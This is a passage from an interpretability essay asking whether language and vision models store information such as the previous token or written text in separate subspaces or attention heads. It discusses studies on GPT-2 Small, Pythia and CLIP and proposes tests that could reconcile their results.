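The learned rotation concentrates the information much better than the original coordinates do, but unevenly. Information about the previous token is almost confined to one subspace, while the two tests in layer 8 are much less clear, and the feature clusters did better on their raw effects (0.73 against 0.63, and 0.74 against 0.50). The average of 0.71 is also consistent with a fair amount of spreading, because an effect shared equally by 29% of the subspaces would give the same score. This average is somewhat optimistic because Huang and Hahn report the settings that did best on this set of tests.

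The original coordinates scored no better than a random rotation, which is the most important result for anyone who cuts hidden states into slices. It suggests that in GPT-2 Small, a slice of consecutive coordinates is about as likely to isolate one of these pieces of information as a random subspace of the same size. There was little theoretical reason to expect otherwise, since one can rotate the hidden state without changing the model's behaviour. Embedding models could differ, especially if their training scores each slice separately.

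Huang and Hahn also looked at what the learned subspaces contain by finding texts whose hidden states nearly match in one subspace. For one occurrence of the token "a" in layer 4, the matches in one subspace were other occurrences of "a"; in a second, tokens that followed "under"; in a third, tokens at around position 118; and in a fourth, tokens from texts about licences and permission. These subspaces kept the same roles for other tokens. This division of one vector into the current word, the previous word, the position and the topic is very close to what people hope to find in heads. However, these are selected examples, some subspaces change their apparent meaning with the context, and some small ones have no clear meaning.

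The method also found subspaces with distinct roles in two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt contained the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. The model could either copy the false statement or recall that the prize was in physics. Qwen normally copied about 60% of the time. It copied every time when one 256-dimensional subspace was patched with values from a text about an invented person, for whom it had nothing to recall. Another patch used values from a text in which only the false statement named an invented person, which left nothing to copy. This had no effect in the same subspace, but a different, 64-dimensional subspace mattered for copying. With the baseline partitions, the two kinds of patch usually had effects in the same subspaces.

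There is reasonable evidence that language models keep some kinds of information in separate subspaces. The clearest cases involve information such as the previous token and the source of a fact, not style or sentence structure.

### Do the heads follow these subspaces?

Many attention heads contain more than one feature, and some features are spread over more than one head. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this attention superposition. They trained a replacement for each attention layer of two language models, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each replacement has thousands of small units, each of which reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction. Only a few units are active at each token. In Pythia, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 of them are active at a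 time. The units are trained to reproduce the output of the whole layer, so they don't have to line up with the original heads.

Many of the units have clear functions. One in layer 5 of Pythia predicts "you" when the current context resembles an earlier one in which "you" came next. Two of the original heads contribute to it almost equally. He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the units are spread over several heads.

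That also means that about three quarters of the units belong mainly to one head. But each head holds many units. With 64 active units and 12 heads, an average head contributes more than five at every token. He and colleagues also point to earlier work on heads that continue sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday or 1 to 2, which found that those heads also handle acronyms, copying and comparisons of numbers. So a head may have a fairly distinct set of units and still handle several different things.

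The design might partly explain how many units stay within one head. In Pythia, each group of 64 units shares one set of query and key matrices, the same size as an original head's, which may make single heads easier to imitate than combinations of heads. But He and colleagues report that the units don't simply copy the original query and key weights.

The strongest recent case for studying heads separately comes from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Writing in a picture can mislead CLIP, so it may label a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" appears on the photo. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of features for each attention head in the last layers of CLIP's image encoder. Some heads had mostly features for written text, while others had mostly features for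 objects.

They then stopped the text-reading heads from passing on information from the image. On photos of objects with misleading sticky notes, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, averaged over five versions of CLIP. On ordinary photos it fell only from 81.5% to 80.5%. These heads matter much more for reading text than for recognising objects, though the experiment didn't test the reverse by removing the object heads.

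Liu and colleagues argue that the head is the right unit for finding features, but their own comparison only partly supports this. They also trained one list of features, of the same total size, on the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer. For these features, the head that contributed most supplied only 10 to 14% of the total. They compare this with the 6 to 8% that each head would supply if all contributed equally, but the largest share is above the average whenever the shares are unequal. A random direction cut into 12 blocks of 64 numbers has about 11% of its squared length in its largest block, so these features hardly follow the head boundaries.

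The joined list also reproduced the layer's output more accurately, while separate lists left about a fifth more of the output unexplained. But separate lists made it easier to find text-reading heads using a score that needs no labels or added text. With a second score, based on how strongly each feature responds to added text, the joined list worked about as well, and so did a method that used no feature lists.

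### What would reconcile the results

The CLIP results are compatible with each other if heads specialise in broad categories while individual features are spread across several heads. The category "written text" covers thousands of words, fonts and letter shapes, so several heads could work mainly on text while sharing the features for any particular word. Linguistic features might follow the same pattern. For example, a group of heads might mostly handle names, with no single head for a particular name.

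The choice of method probably matters too. A list trained on one head can't contain a feature spread over several, so every feature it finds will belong to one head. A list trained on joined outputs tends to contain features that span heads. If two heads often write related information at the same token, describing both with a single feature takes fewer features than describing them separately, even if the heads obtained the information from different words. The units in He and colleagues' replacement layers fall between these extremes, because each unit has only one attention pattern and can't easily combine two heads that attend to different words. This could explain why most units in Pythia stay within one head while the joined features in CLIP rarely do, though the two studies also differ in their models and in how they measure spread.

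Applying all three methods to the same language model would separate these explanations. For each method that allows features to cross heads, researchers could measure how much of a feature comes from its main head, then repeat the measurement on randomly rotated blocks, a test missing from Multi-Head RAG. If the shares were clearly higher for the real heads, this would suggest that features follow the head boundaries to some extent. Melander and colleagues' comparison of real heads with shuffled groups in an image model suggests that the difference might be small.

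One can also compare the heads directly with the subspaces that neighbour distance minimisation finds. Huang and Hahn propose using a model's weights to work out which subspaces each head reads from and writes to. For example, one could calculate the share of a head's squared value-matrix weights that falls within each subspace. For a random matrix, a 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would contain about 8%. If 60% of a head's squared weights fell in the subspace for the previous token, the head would largely match a feature the model uses. If most heads were close to 8% for every subspace of that size, the model could have well-separated features without having a head for any of them.
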